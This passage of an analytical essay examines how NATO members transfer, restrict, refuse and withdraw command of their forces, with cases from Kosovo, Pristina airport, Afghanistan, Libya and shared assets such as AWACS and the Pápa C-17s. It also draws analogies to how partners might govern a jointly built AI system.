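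The response force's fastest element was a brigade-sized spearhead that could begin to move within days. Finabel (2025), an organisation that promotes cooperation between European armies, wrote that SACEUR could "technically authorise deployment" of the spearhead, but that consulting national parliaments might cause delays that defeated its purpose. This does not quite fit the ministers' 2015 decision, which left deployment to the Council. On either account, SACEUR could not be sure of getting the troops on time.

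Russia's invasion of Ukraine tested the procedure. The Council reached consensus within a day and activated NATO's defence plans at SACEUR's request on 24 February 2022, the day the invasion began. NATO then activated about a third of its response force, including some 7,000 American troops, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *NATO Activates Response Force; Austin Calls on Allies to Increase Contributions*. Lopez (2022), in *With activation of NATO Response Force, US military ready to provide forces*, reports that the Pentagon's spokesman nevertheless described the activation as notice to members that NATO might call on them for support, and said that the United States was ready to provide forces if asked. Activating the plans let SACEUR request troops quickly, but each government still had to respond to the request.

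A battalion that can leave in five days is of little use in the first week of a war if its parliament needs two weeks to approve the deployment. According to the 2025 manual, reinforcements may need further approval even after NATO's political authorities have approved the operation, and planners mark the waiting time in the deployment timetable. Members can let SACEUR act faster by widening the standing arrangements or having their parliaments consent in advance to particular plans. Either way, they give up a chance to refuse once they know what the crisis looks like.

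### How a nation takes its forces back

Most transfers end without a dispute when the time limit in the national message runs out, another country's unit takes over, or the operation finishes. A government that wants its forces back sooner informs SACEUR and the other members. The withdrawal needs no Council vote, so another member cannot use the consensus rule to block it, as it could block an operation.

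A country can withdraw a promise of forces more easily than the forces themselves. On 3 June 2026, US European Command announced that the United States would commit fewer forces to NATO in a crisis, according to Chomsky's *U.S. reduces forces committed to NATO Force Model*. The allies had learned of the reduction on 22 May, less than two weeks before a conference at SHAPE where members offered forces for the defence plans. Großwald's *Grynkewich Details US NATO Force Model Cuts*, citing the German magazine *Spiegel*, reported that a third fewer American fighters would be available. The United States also offered fewer destroyers to the crisis pool, and no submarines.

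General Alexus Grynkewich, the current SACEUR, had to ask the Europeans and Canada to fill the gaps quickly. He also heads the American command that had announced the cut. *US tells Europe, Canada to boost NATO air and naval forces* (Siebold, 2026) quoted a spokesman for the NATO headquarters: "Nations just need to assign the capabilities they have to NATO". A senior NATO official insisted that the allies could manage the change without a significant gap. According to the UK Defence Journal's *Europe to backfill as US trims NATO force pledges*, the same official described the Force Model as the forces that SACEUR "knows he can count on". That description is awkward because the largest contributor to the pool had just reduced it.

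Spain's withdrawal from Kosovo was harder on the allies because the troops were already there. On 19 March 2009 the Spanish defence minister, Carme Chacón, told Spanish soldiers at their base in Kosovo that they would all be home by the end of the summer. About 620 were serving in NATO's peacekeeping force. Spain had not recognised Kosovo's 2008 declaration of independence, and Chacón said the mission was complete.

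The allies objected mainly to how Spain had made the decision. NATO's secretary general criticised the lack of consultation, and the US State Department said it was "deeply disappointed". Members of the force had a political understanding that they had gone in together and would leave together, but it gave nobody the power to hold Spain to it. The Spanish government softened its tone within days and promised to coordinate the timetable with its allies, but it did not reverse the decision, and the troops left by the autumn.

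NATO had about six months to replace them in a fairly calm province, and in June 2009 its defence ministers agreed to shrink the whole force anyway. The case confirms that a member can leave a running mission against its allies' wishes, with some embarrassment, but it is weak evidence about a withdrawal in the middle of a war.

### France leaves the command structure and comes back

France's withdrawal in 1966 was much larger. President Charles de Gaulle objected to an integrated command that he regarded as American, and he had already withdrawn the French Mediterranean fleet from NATO in 1959 and the Atlantic fleet in 1963. On 7 March 1966 he wrote to President Lyndon Johnson that France would stop taking part in the integrated commands and would no longer put forces at NATO's disposal. France would remain a party to the North Atlantic Treaty and bound by its promise of mutual defence.

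His government announced that French forces in Germany would leave NATO's command on 1 July 1966, less than four months after the letter, and that allied headquarters and foreign troops had to leave France by 1 April 1967. The other fourteen members declared that an integrated organisation was still essential, but they complied. Johnson told his officials not to quarrel with de Gaulle. SHAPE moved from its site near Paris to Mons, and the headquarters at Fontainebleau moved to Brunssum.

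France probably had no right to do this alone, since the 1954 resolution required NATO's agreement to keep such forces under national command. De Gaulle went ahead without it. The allies could protest, but they could not make a French division obey SACEUR without a confrontation with France, which none of them wanted.

Moving its headquarters caused NATO more trouble than losing command of the French divisions. The divisions stayed in Germany under an agreement with the West German government, and in 1967 the French chief of staff and SACEUR agreed on how the divisions might fight alongside NATO if France chose to join in. NATO could plan around troops that might not come, but it lost the use of bases, depots and airspace that belonged to France.

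France also continued to lend forces case by case. French soldiers served under NATO commanders in Bosnia, Kosovo and Afghanistan while France was still outside the integrated structure. President Nicolas Sarkozy announced in March 2009 that France would rejoin that structure, and the alliance welcomed the decision at its summit in April. French officers returned to NATO's headquarters in large numbers, and a French general took one of the alliance's two top military posts, leading the strategic command responsible for doctrine, training and future capabilities. But France stayed out of the group in which members discuss nuclear policy, kept its policy of not placing forces permanently under NATO command in peacetime, and promised SACEUR no additional forces.

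### New commanders in 2026

The same distinction matters for the changes that members agreed on 6 February 2026. European officers are to lead all three joint force commands, the headquarters that would direct operations in a crisis or war. NATO said it would phase them in over several years, as officers' normal terms ended.

| Post | Who leads it under the 2026 agreement |
|---|---|
| SACEUR | United States, as before |
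| Joint Force Command Norfolk | United Kingdom (since September 2026), previously the United States |
| Joint Force Command Naples | Italy, previously the United States |
| Joint Force Command Brunssum | Germany and Poland in rotation |
| Allied Air Command and Allied Land Command | United States, as before |
| Allied Maritime Command | United States, previously a European officer |

None of this transfers any forces. An Italian officer at Naples will be able to give orders to an American destroyer only if the United States transfers it to SACEUR and SACEUR delegates enough authority to Naples. The same rule would have applied to an American in that NATO post, though he might also have held a national post that let him command American ships directly. The heads of the three US-led commands can still hold both kinds of post. Since 2022, for example, the commander of US Army forces in Europe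 has also led Allied Land Command.

A month before the agreement, Ruiz Palmer and Simón had argued that command posts should pass to Europeans only as European forces became able to fill them. They warned that European officers might otherwise hold senior positions without real control of the forces and support they needed, such as intelligence, long-range missiles and air transport, much of it American. The members agreed to the handover anyway, and less than four months later the United States reduced its contribution to the crisis pool. In *Europeanising NATO* (2026), an October brief from the Estonian research centre ICDS, Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli were still asking whether the European-led commands had the staff, authority and access to capabilities that their responsibilities required.

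## How can a government limit or refuse orders after the transfer?

Suppose the Dutch brigade is now in Lithuania under a NATO general, who orders it to shell a small town across the river where Russian guns are hidden among the houses. The Dutch government objects. It could end the transfer, but calling home 4,000 soldiers would be a drastic response to one order. Governments also have less drastic ways to refuse, which they used heavily in Kosovo and Afghanistan.

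### Ways of saying no

The mildest limit a government can set is a caveat, a restriction on how, where or for what purpose others may use the transferred forces. Some caveats are in writing. For example, the Netherlands might state in its transfer message that the brigade may not leave Lithuania or fire artillery into built-up areas. The NATO general may not like this, but he knows about it before the battle and can give those fire missions to a German battery.

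Unwritten caveats cause more trouble because nobody can plan around them. The general discovers them only when he gives the order. The Dutch brigadier may know that his minister is nervous about civilian deaths, and so reply that his guns are short of ammunition or that he needs to check with The Hague.

A government can also use rules of engagement, which tell soldiers when they may open fire. The Council approves one set for the whole operation. A member may give its own troops stricter rules but not looser ones, so soldiers from two countries at the same checkpoint may have different instructions about an approaching car.

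Each contingent also has a senior national officer, whom a sensible NATO commander consults before asking for anything unusual. If this officer refuses an order on his government's behalf, soldiers say that he has played the red card. The British journalist Robert Fox (1999), in *Gen. Strangelove and the Wimps*, traces the practice to operational control, which covers only the mission that the Council has approved. That explains why an officer can reject an order outside the mission, since the commander had no authority to give it. But governments have also refused orders that fell well within the mission, and they could do so because they had kept full command.

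The surest method is never to transfer the forces. In 1999 General Wesley Clark, then SACEUR, wanted Apache attack helicopters for the war over Kosovo and requested them through his American post. *Disjointed War* (Nardulli, Perry and colleagues, 2002) reports that all four US services disagreed with the request. Washington authorised the helicopters' deployment to Albania but not their use, and they never fought. Clark commanded both NATO's operations and American forces in Europe, but he could not send the helicopters across the border.

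### Choosing targets in Kosovo

On 24 March 1999 NATO began bombing Yugoslavia to stop its forces from killing and expelling ethnic Albanians in Kosovo, a province of Serbia. NATO's leaders expected the campaign to last a few days, but it lasted 78 days and took more than 38,000 flights. Thirteen of the nineteen members took part in the air operation, under Admiral James Ellis, the American head of NATO's southern command in Naples. Lieutenant General Michael Short, another American, ran the air war for him.

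Short said in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander*, a talk he gave after he retired, that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin had approved fixed targets one at a time. He could choose only mobile targets such as tanks, which he thought hardly worth bombing. He had assumed that politicians would give him broad aims and leave the targets to him.

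*European Contributions to Operation Allied Force* (Peters, Johnson and colleagues, 2001), a study for the American research organisation RAND, describes the approval process for targets. NATO started with 169 targets on file, 51 of them approved, and had more than 976 on file by June. A board that Short co-chaired recommended each new target to Ellis, who passed it to Clark to check against the Council's guidelines. Then officers and politicians in the member states examined the aiming points, the proposed bombs and the likely civilian deaths. By the Pentagon's estimate, more than 80 per cent of the targets NATO struck in the first four weeks were ones it had already hit, largely because so few others had approval.

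RAND researchers disagree about how many governments approved individual targets in the Kosovo air campaign. Peters and colleagues write that in the first weeks all nineteen allied governments had to approve every target. According to Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, the nineteen decided only on phases of the campaign and categories of target, and from 30 March only Britain, France and the United States reviewed individual aiming points. A country as small as Luxembourg probably did not study several hundred aiming points, but a small country could object when it cared enough. The Netherlands consistently opposed bombing the presidential palace in Belgrade because a Rembrandt hung on the first floor.

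Governments had another chance to refuse a target after it was approved. Every day Short's staff sent out the air tasking order, which told a thousand or more aircraft what to attack the next day. He then had to wait while the contributing nations consulted their capitals. If a government quickly rejected a target, Short gave it to a country with a less restrictive view of the law. If the aircraft were already in the air, he cancelled the strike. Clark later testified that pilots had turned round in flight because of a legal objection from home.

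Lambeth describes three kinds of refusal, which had quite different effects on the campaign:

| What the government refused | Example from 1999 | Could someone else carry out the strike? |
|---|---|---|
| The use of its own aircraft | Nations that rejected a target in the daily order | Yes, if the refusal came in time |
| The use of its territory | Britain, for American bombers at Fairford and fighters at Lakenheath | Yes, from a base in another country |
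| The target itself | France, for bridges in Belgrade | No |

The British case is unusual because the aircraft, crews and bombs were all American. Short said the British parliament had to approve the aircraft's targets, though he presumably meant the government. Britain had this power because the aircraft flew from runways on its soil.

France vetoed more targets than anyone else. It repeatedly refused to authorise strikes in Montenegro, the smaller of Yugoslavia's two republics, which it considered less hostile to the West, and it opposed attacks on oil refineries, television towers and the power grid. France sometimes withdrew its objections. It blocked an attack on some power lines because a hospital was nearby, but agreed after the Americans told it about a secret weapon that would use graphite fibres to short out the lines for a few hours without destroying them.

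Full command lets a government hold back its own aircraft, but it doesn't let that government stop its allies from striking a target. France could forbid a target for the whole alliance because NATO decides by consensus and its allies wanted to keep France in the campaign. Partners in a joint AI project would need to decide whether a member that dislikes a task may only stay out of it or may also stop the others from going ahead.

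### Aircraft outside NATO's orders

The United States kept some of its most valuable weapons out of NATO's tasking order. It put B-2 bombers, F-117 stealth aircraft and cruise missiles in a separate order that only American officials received. General John Jumper, who headed the US Air Force in Europe, kept operational control of the bombers and stealth aircraft and gave Short tactical control, in the American sense of both terms. Short held an American post as well as his NATO one, so he directed the aircraft under both orders.

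The Americans wanted to protect their technology and were afraid of leaks. They had some reason to be, since Clark said after the war that at least one ally had passed secret targeting information to Yugoslavia. But because of the secrecy, American aircraft turned up on NATO's radar screens without warning, and Short had to keep telling allied leaders to "trust me". An American admiral recalled that NATO did not see the target lists until the day they were needed for planning. Some of the answers Short complained about may therefore have been late because the questions were sent late.

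In November 1999 the French defence ministry complained that the United States had conducted part of the campaign "outside the strict framework of NATO and its procedures". The complaint was fair, but the separate order did not free the Americans from their allies entirely. By Lambeth's account, American strikes outside NATO's chain of command still needed outside review if the target was politically important or close to civilians. The United States therefore could not use B-2 missions hidden from the French to bypass a French objection to a target such as a bridge in central Belgrade.

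### Was Short right to complain?

Short's best example is a limit on attacking bridges. About fifty days into the war, NATO aircraft hit a bridge near the city of Nis on a market day, with about twenty civilians on or near it. NATO's leaders then allowed attacks on bridges only between ten at night and three in the morning. Short reckoned that the Yugoslavs would notice in about two days and could then leave their bridges undefended for nineteen hours a day and wait for his pilots during the other five. He thought this made the attacks several times more dangerous for the crews.

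He also resented that a country supplying less than a tenth of the effort could tell the United States what not to bomb. He called the result in Kosovo "victory by happenstance more than victory by design". He would have preferred the arrangement of the 1991 Gulf War, in which countries joined on American terms or stayed home.

Clark disagreed, although he had pushed for heavier bombing himself. He told the American documentary series Frontline, in *General Wesley Clark*, that it had never made sense "to shatter NATO in order to drop a few more bombs". NATO did risk splitting. More than 90 per cent of Greeks opposed the campaign in polls, and the governing coalitions in Germany and Italy looked fragile. NATO's aircraft depended on Italian airfields. Peters and colleagues conclude that the slow pace left time for the consultation needed to prevent defections. President Clinton's national security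 adviser, Sandy Berger, similarly defended the American promise not to send ground troops, because he thought NATO would have lost without it. Because of the promise, the Yugoslavs also knew they could safely scatter and hide their tanks. Still, NATO stayed together for 78 days and Yugoslavia accepted its terms.

Clark has the stronger argument about consent in general, but it does not justify every veto. Nobody knows whether Greece would have left over a strike on one more oil refinery. Short proposed a moderate remedy, in which leaders would approve whole categories of target and then list individual exceptions. The Council began approving targets by category within weeks, and the alliance survived, so the Council had probably been reviewing more than it needed to. The larger members still checked sensitive targets one by one.

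Short also blamed the allies for some problems that were American. The White House approved targets too. The Joint Chiefs of Staff forbade American forces to use cluster bombs and put some targets off limits. The US government had strongly supported a short campaign, which is why nobody had prepared enough targets for a long one. Short wanted to concentrate on government buildings and power plants around Belgrade, but Clark, who spoke to him by video every day, insisted on going after Yugoslav troops in Kosovo and usually won.

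### Pristina airport

The most famous red card came just after the bombing ended on 10 June 1999. A NATO peacekeeping force under Lieutenant General Mike Jackson, a British officer, was waiting in Macedonia to enter Kosovo. Russia wanted its own sector, and a column of 200 or 300 Russian peacekeepers drove overnight from Bosnia to the airport at Pristina, Kosovo's capital.

Clark gave two orders that later accounts tend to treat as one. On 11 June he wanted British and French airborne troops to take the airport and keep the Russians out. The British paratroopers were standing by with their helicopters running when, in Fox's account, the operation stopped. Governments had also delayed the main advance by 24 hours because several contingents, particularly the American one, were not ready. The Russians reached the airport first. Gregory (2014), in *Turning Point*, says Jackson met the Russian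 general on 11 June, while Fox puts his arrival a day later.

On 12 June Russia was preparing to fly in 2,500 paratroopers. Clark's second order was to put helicopters on the runways so that the transport planes could not land, and he asked Ellis for American helicopters. Wikipedia's *Incident at Pristina airport* reports that the US brigade first opted out, then rang back two hours later to say that the operation was on again, but by then the weather was too bad. Jackson refused to give the order.

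The next morning Clark met Jackson at Jackson's headquarters in Skopje. In a version of the argument reposted by the blogger Graham King, Clark said that as SACEUR he had the authority to give the order, and that NATO's secretary general supported him. Jackson said Clark did not have that authority, and added, "Sir, I'm not starting World War Three for you."

Clark told the rest of the story in Fresh Air's *General Wesley Clark discusses his new memoir* (2001). He said he told Jackson to accept the order or resign. Jackson then accepted it, but asked to block the runways with British armoured vehicles instead of American helicopters, and Clark agreed. One of Jackson's subordinates telephoned London, which forbade the use of the vehicles.

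Nobody blocked the runways, but the Russian reinforcements did not come. Hungary and Romania closed their airspace to the transport planes, Gregory says Bulgaria did too, and President Boris Yeltsin called off the flight. Jackson's troops surrounded the airport and waited. James Blunt, an officer among them who later became a pop singer, recalled in *How James Blunt saved us from World War 3* that after a couple of days the Russians had no food or water and asked to share the airfield. On 18 June Russia agreed to spread its peacekeepers among NATO's sectors.

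The accounts differ on whether Jackson disobeyed. *Newsweek* reported that he had flatly refused the order. The Irish Times' *'Clash of the generals' hints at US, British tensions* reports that Downing Street called this a "distorted caricature". Fox says Jackson did not exactly refuse but pointed out that the French, the Americans and finally the British were playing their red cards. Clark says Jackson refused one day and accepted the next. *Newsweek* apparently dated their meeting to 24 June, which is almost certainly wrong, since the Russians had settled six days earlier.

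They also differ on what Washington wanted. Clark said in 2001 that the United States was willing to take the risk and that London had blocked it. Fox wrote that General Hugh Shelton, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and his British counterpart discussed Clark's plan and decided not to endorse it. Jonathan Eyal, a British defence analyst, doubted that Clark would have acted without American support. The US brigade's change of mind suggests that Washington may not have held one position all weekend. It certainly wanted to stop the Russian planes, because it persuaded Hungary and Romania to close their airspace.

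### A safeguard or a breach?

In September 1999 Shelton told the Senate's armed services committee that he found Jackson's actions "troubling". If Fox is right, Shelton was criticising a decision he had supported in June. Senator John Warner, the committee's chairman, said that the central issue was unity of command and that an effective military could not have "second-guessing at every level of command". He warned that the United States might have to insist on American officers in all of NATO's key posts.

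Clark, who had the most reason to be angry, defended the system. He said that London's refusal was "the way NATO operations work", not insubordination, and that the United States insists on the same right. He said Americans had seldom needed to use that right because an American was usually in command when their troops went in. Once they were serving under other nations' officers in Kosovo, they used it freely. Washington did not want its troops to leave their own sector except in an emergency, and Fox wrote that the Americans played more red cards than anyone.

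Warner's objection is stronger against Jackson than against London. The red card belongs to the governments that supply the troops, and Jackson was a NATO commander, so he disobeyed his superior when he refused to pass on the order for the helicopters, even if he was right. London used an authority it had never transferred when it refused the use of its armoured vehicles. Disobedience and national refusal become hard to tell apart when a NATO commander uses his home government to escape an order he dislikes, and Jackson came close to doing that.

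The red card worked as a safeguard. Blocking the runways might have led to shooting between NATO and Russian soldiers, and Eyal thought it would have caused the worst diplomatic crisis since the end of the Cold War. But London's refusal did nothing to stop the Russian planes. If Hungary and Romania had let them through, Jackson might have had 2,500 more Russians at the airport, and more people would have listened to Warner.

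### Caveats in Afghanistan

Governments refused individual orders over a single weekend at Pristina, but in Afghanistan they restricted their troops for years. NATO took over the international force there in 2003, and about fifty countries eventually contributed. In *NATO in Afghanistan* (2014), the political scientists David Auerswald and Stephen Saideman compared a range of these countries. They interviewed officers and officials to assess how tightly each government controlled where its troops could go, what they could do there and how often their commander had to call their capital. They then looked for what the strict governments had in common.

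Political institutions explained how tightly countries restricted their troops better than public opinion did, since the war was unpopular in many countries whose troops fought with few restrictions. Under a president or a single-party cabinet, one person can usually decide. That leader gives the commander more freedom if he cares mainly about results, and less if he worries mainly about what the soldiers might do wrong. Coalition governments have to bargain, and the reluctant partner often wants restrictions in return for its support. Auerswald and Saideman found that coalitions therefore tended to have tighter caveats.

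Germany limited how NATO could use its troops in Afghanistan. Its parliament had to renew the mission regularly, and the mandate kept most of the troops in the north, which was calmer than the south for most of the war. Until 2009 Germany also told its soldiers to use lethal force only against an attack that was under way or about to begin, although NATO's rules allowed broader use of it. The Dutch fought in the southern province of Uruzgan, but their governing coalition collapsed in February 2010 over whether to stay, and the troops began to leave that August.

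How tightly a government restricts its troops can depend heavily on one person. Canadian officers in Kabul in the early years often had to ask Ottawa for permission, but commanders in Kandahar had much more freedom after General Rick Hillier became Canada's top officer in 2005. In France, President Nicolas Sarkozy loosened the restrictions kept under Jacques Chirac. Denmark is harder to explain because it had coalition governments and still fought in Helmand, one of the most violent provinces, with few caveats. Auerswald and Saideman attribute this to the coalition's right-of-centre politics. Their theory is most useful for coalitions. For presidents and single-party cabinets, it predicts that the outcome depends on the leader, which is probably true but does not help a NATO planner much before an election.

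In 2008 *Der Spiegel* reported that German special forces had tracked down a Taliban commander whom they linked to a bombing that killed dozens of people, but had let him escape because Germany's caveats barred them from shooting unless he attacked them. Caveats also shifted danger onto other countries. Canada, which never had many more than 3,000 troops in Afghanistan, lost 158 soldiers, while Germany, which had about 5,000 at its peak, lost 59. The difference reflects the provinces they served in as well as their rules, but Canadians noticed it. In 2008 an official Canadian panel recommended leaving Kandahar unless an ally sent another 1,000 soldiers.

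It is much harder to show that caveats changed the result of the war. American and British troops had fewer restrictions, and they did not defeat the Taliban in Helmand either. If NATO had banned caveats, the German parliament might well have sent no troops rather than 5,000 without restrictions, and another country would have had to hold the north. At the 2006 Riga summit, members compromised by agreeing to help one another in an emergency regardless of their caveats.

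### Approving a war and staying out of it

A government can also approve an operation and contribute nothing to the part it dislikes. In March 2011 the Council agreed to take command of the air campaign over Libya, where Muammar Gaddafi's forces were attacking rebels and civilians. All 28 members had to consent, but only eight bombed targets on the ground: Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, France, Italy, Norway and the United States. The Netherlands sent fighters to patrol the sky but did not let them bomb. Germany stayed out of the campaign and withdrew its crews from NATO's jointly owned radar aircraft.

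This made consensus easier to reach than in 1999, because a doubtful government could let the others go ahead without risking its own pilots. It also left a few countries with most of the work. Robert Gates, the American defence secretary, complained in June that year that fewer than half the members were taking part and fewer than a third had joined the strikes. He added that many of the absent allies stayed out because they lacked the aircraft, bombs or intelligence to join in, not because they refused.

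## Who gives the orders when members own an asset together, or one member holds the key?

In the Libyan war, Germany could withdraw its crews from the radar aircraft, but not the aircraft, which NATO owned. A jointly built AI would be more like those aircraft than like the Dutch brigade, because no single partner could withdraw it.

NATO members also share cargo planes and nuclear weapons, and since 2025 an AI system. The arrangements differ a good deal:

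| Asset | Who owns it | Who staffs it | Who assigns the work | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AWACS radar aircraft | NATO | Mixed crews from 19 countries | SACEUR, for operations the Council has approved | The Council or SACEUR; a member can withdraw only its own people |
| C-17 cargo planes at Pápa | Twelve countries together | Mixed crews | Each member, within the flying hours it has bought | No member can stop another's flight |
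| American bombs in Europe | United States | American custodians, allied pilots | NATO gives the mission, the United States releases the bomb | The United States; an ally can hold back its own aircraft |
| British nuclear submarines | United Kingdom | British crews | The British government, including at SACEUR's request | The British prime minister |
| Maven Smart System | Palantir supplies it to NATO | NATO headquarters staff | Probably SACEUR's headquarters | Disputed |

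### The radar aircraft at Geilenkirchen

In December 1978 NATO's defence ministers approved the joint purchase of 18 AWACS aircraft, Boeing 707s with a large rotating radar dome on top. The radar can find a low-flying aircraft 400 kilometres away, and the crew can direct allied fighters towards it. The participating countries have since spent or committed about 13 billion dollars on the programme, according to NATO's *AWACS*. The aircraft belong to no country's air force. They are registered in Luxembourg, which had no air force of its own, according to The National Interest's *It's not a Pancake, that Weird Disk Attached to the Plane*.

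Sixteen members run the programme through a joint organisation that reports to the Council. Its agency at Brunssum handles upgrades, and a military force based at Geilenkirchen in western Germany flies the aircraft. The force's commander reports to SACEUR. NATO also writes that the force flies missions "as instructed by" the agency, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of its description. The sentence is probably loosely worded, since the agency's work is procurement and engineering. But the agency's general manager shares responsibility with the force commander for certifying that the aircraft are fit to fly, so someone outside the chain of command has a say, on technical grounds, in whether the fleet flies at all.

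NATO has more authority over these aircraft than over a brigade that a member lends it. In 2012 NATO wrote that the force's headquarters "exercises administrative control over the force", a power that no NATO commander has over forces nations assign to him. But the crew of each aircraft, three flight crew and about twelve people who work the radar and radios, remain members of their own countries' armed forces. Germany can therefore recall a German radar operator, although it cannot recall an aircraft.

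Members can also limit the work when they approve it. In early 2016 the United States asked for AWACS help in the war against Islamic State, but some allies did not want NATO to become a party to it. Defence ministers at first agreed only that NATO's aircraft would fill in for national ones that members sent to the coalition. In July the allies agreed in principle to support the coalition directly, and the first flight took place on 20 October. The aircraft stayed over Turkey or in international airspace, used radar to see into Iraq and Syria, and did not coordinate air strikes or control fighters. These limits applied to the aircraft regardless of who was on board, so no country needed its own caveat to keep NATO's radar operators out of the bombing.

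### When must the German parliament agree?

In 1993 AWACS crews were helping to enforce a United Nations ban on military flights over Bosnia. The Free Democrats, though part of Germany's governing coalition, asked the Federal Constitutional Court to order the German crew members off the aircraft. The court refused an injunction that April. Germans made up about a third of the unit, and the judges thought that removing them just as enforcement began would endanger the operation and damage the allies' trust in Germany.

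The final judgment, on 12 July 1994, allowed German forces to take part in such operations if the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, consented. *Parliamentary Consent to the Use of German Armed Forces Abroad* (2019) explains that the requirement applies where involvement in hostilities is likely, and that the Bundestag may not determine an operation's "modalities", size or duration, or how Germany coordinates with international organisations. Those decisions belong to the government and NATO. Under a 2005 law that keeps this division, the Bundestag must accept or reject the government's request as it stands, though it may later revoke its consent.

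Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had not settled how dangerous an operation had to be before the Bundestag had to vote on it. In February 2003, with an American invasion of Iraq approaching, NATO sent AWACS aircraft to protect Turkey from an Iraqi attack. Chancellor Gerhard Schröder's government treated the flights as routine and did not ask the Bundestag for approval. The Free Democrats, by then in opposition, asked the court to let the German crews continue only if parliament approved (Federal Constitutional Court, 2003). The court accepted that the operation might need approval, but it applied a stricter test to injunctions that affect foreign policy. It refused the request, and the crews flew until 17 April.

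The Free Democrats won five years later, in May 2008, when the Federal Constitutional Court (2008) ruled that the government had violated the Bundestag's right of participation by not seeking its approval. The aircraft carried no weapons, but a crew watching the Turkish border could have directed fighters against Iraqi aircraft, so the Germans on board might have been drawn into the fighting. The need for approval depends on whether the circumstances of a particular deployment make such involvement a concrete prospect, so a government can't avoid a vote by calling a flight routine.

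The judgment came long after the 2003 flights had ended, so it had no effect on them. It also completed an odd shift in the court's position. According to the Bundestag research note *Parlamentsheer unter exekutivem Befehl* (2008), the court had stressed the executive's freedom in foreign policy in a 1984 case about the stationing of American Pershing nuclear missiles in Germany. The government could accept those missiles without parliament's consent, but it now needed consent to put a radar operator in an unarmed aircraft.

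### Flying without the Germans

In March 2011 Germany abstained when the UN Security Council authorised force in Libya. NATO's AWACS aircraft over the Mediterranean were going to help enforce the resolution, and their German crew members could not stay on board without a Bundestag vote, which the government did not want. It withdrew them, about 60 or 70 people according to press accounts. In the same week it asked the Bundestag to let German crews join AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which it had declined to do a few months earlier. The Bundestag agreed, which freed crews from other countries for Libya.

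Germany used its right to refuse to take part in the Libyan operation, but that right covered only its own people, so NATO's jointly owned AWACS planes still flew. Over the operation's seven months, they directed all of the alliance's other aircraft there, including its fighters, tankers and drones.

The fleet may not always be able to do without the Germans. The Libyan war occupied only a few aircraft at a time, and the Germans were relieving their colleagues elsewhere. In a war with Russia, the fleet might have to keep several aircraft in the air around the clock for months, and losing a third of the crews would probably ground some of the planes. Germany also hosts the fleet and could in theory close the runway at Geilenkirchen, as France expelled NATO's headquarters in 1966. Germany did not try to do so in 2011, but closing the runway would hurt the fleet more than the loss of any crew.

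A partner in a joint AI project would be in a similar position if it could withdraw its engineers but not the system. Its refusal would have a practical effect if the engineers were hard to replace or the data centre were on its territory.

### A new fleet with different owners

Fourteen of the original aircraft are still flying, and the sixteen programme members are paying a billion dollars for a final upgrade to keep them in service until 2035. In November 2023 NATO chose the Boeing E-7A as the successor and planned to buy six. Then the US Air Force dropped its own order, and in November 2025 the Dutch defence ministry, acting for the buyers, announced that they had cancelled theirs because the project had lost its "strategic and financial basis". The United States did not need a veto, because it was the largest customer and the others could not sensibly go on without it.

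In July 2026 eleven allies announced that they would jointly buy up to ten GlobalEye aircraft from the Swedish company Saab. *NATO selects Saab’s GlobalEye as new AWACS* (Singsit, 2026) reported that formal negotiations were beginning. *Dutch GlobalEye deal leaves big questions unanswered* (Felstead, 2026) shows that the buyers differ from the owners of the present AWACS fleet. Seven countries are in both groups. Canada, Latvia, Lithuania and Sweden are new, and nine present owners have stayed out, including the United States, Italy, Greece and Turkey. Three of the present fleet's four forward operating sites are in Italy, Greece and Turkey. If the present arrangements carry over, an American SACEUR will assign work to a fleet in which the United States owns no share.

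Some members also want aircraft of their own. Eight allies launched a parallel scheme on the same day to coordinate purchases for national or multinational fleets, and in September the Netherlands signed a letter of intent for a single GlobalEye that it would own outright. One aircraft can't watch a border continuously, but the Dutch government could decide where it flies without waiting for SACEUR or the Council.

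### Buying hours at Pápa

In 2006 several European countries needed to move heavy equipment over long distances, but none of the smaller ones could afford a fleet of C-17s, large American transport aircraft. Ten NATO members, including the United States, joined Sweden and Finland in buying three, which are based at Pápa air base in Hungary. Sweden and Finland were not yet in NATO, so the group set up its Strategic Airlift Capability outside the alliance's chain of command, and SACEUR does not assign the planes' work.

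Each member signs up for a number of flying hours a year and pays its share of the costs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Team Airlift* compares the scheme to a time-share in a business jet. A country that buys more hours must also post more people to the wing that flies the aircraft. In 2011 the members budgeted for a combined 3,165 hours a year, and the United States supplied a third of the money, a third of the staff and one of the aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *C-17s in Hungary* (2011).

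Each member uses its hours for its own purposes, so the aircraft are tasked by quota. A flight from Hungary to Haiti and back takes a little over twenty hours, so a small country with 50 hours could send relief supplies there twice in a year without the agreement of the other eleven members. If it needed more hours, it could trade with another member, as U.S. Air Forces in Europe's *NATO forces a step closer to attaining C-17s* explains. The aircraft have flown to Haiti after its earthquake and to flooded parts of Pakistan, but in the early years they flew most often to NATO's bases in Afghanistan.

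No member can veto another's mission, but any member can keep its own people from taking part. Some countries gave the wing a list of places where their crews could not go, and for those destinations the planners had to find a crew from another country. The wing's commander, then an American colonel, could direct everyone in the unit, but he could not discipline anyone outside the US Air Force or order people to support a mission their country had not approved.

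A quota sets how much use of the aircraft each member gets, but not whose mission goes first when too few aircraft are working. When one commander handed over the wing in June 2011, he told his successor that one aircraft had broken down in Afghanistan, another was broken at the base, and six priority missions had to leave by Tuesday. A steering committee of the members plans the year's flights and leaves some slack for emergencies. If two members still want the same aircraft and can't agree, the wing commander decides, though as of 2011 no commander had needed to.

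The wing was only a few years old at that point, so its clean record is modest evidence. But its members have stayed. Their agreement runs for thirty years, and in December 2020 Jennings (2020) reported that the same twelve countries were considering extending it beyond 2038 and perhaps adding aircraft.

Airlift is also easy to share. When Norway flies cargo, it uses hours it has paid for and takes nothing from Hungary. Major General Mark Schissler, the American who chaired the steering committee, thought a shared fighter unit would be much harder, because the members would have to agree on who could give attack orders and under what conditions. Time on a shared AI system could be divided as easily as time on a C-17, but some of the work might be more like a fighter's than a cargo plane's. One partner could use its hours for something that endangered the others, and a quota alone would give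 them no way to object.

The equality has limits, too. Eleven countries could use their flying hours without asking Washington about each flight, but they could not have kept the aircraft flying for long without American help. The crews trained in Oklahoma, Boeing staff did nearly all the maintenance, and the aircraft had to go to Mississippi for major checks.

### Two orders for one bomb

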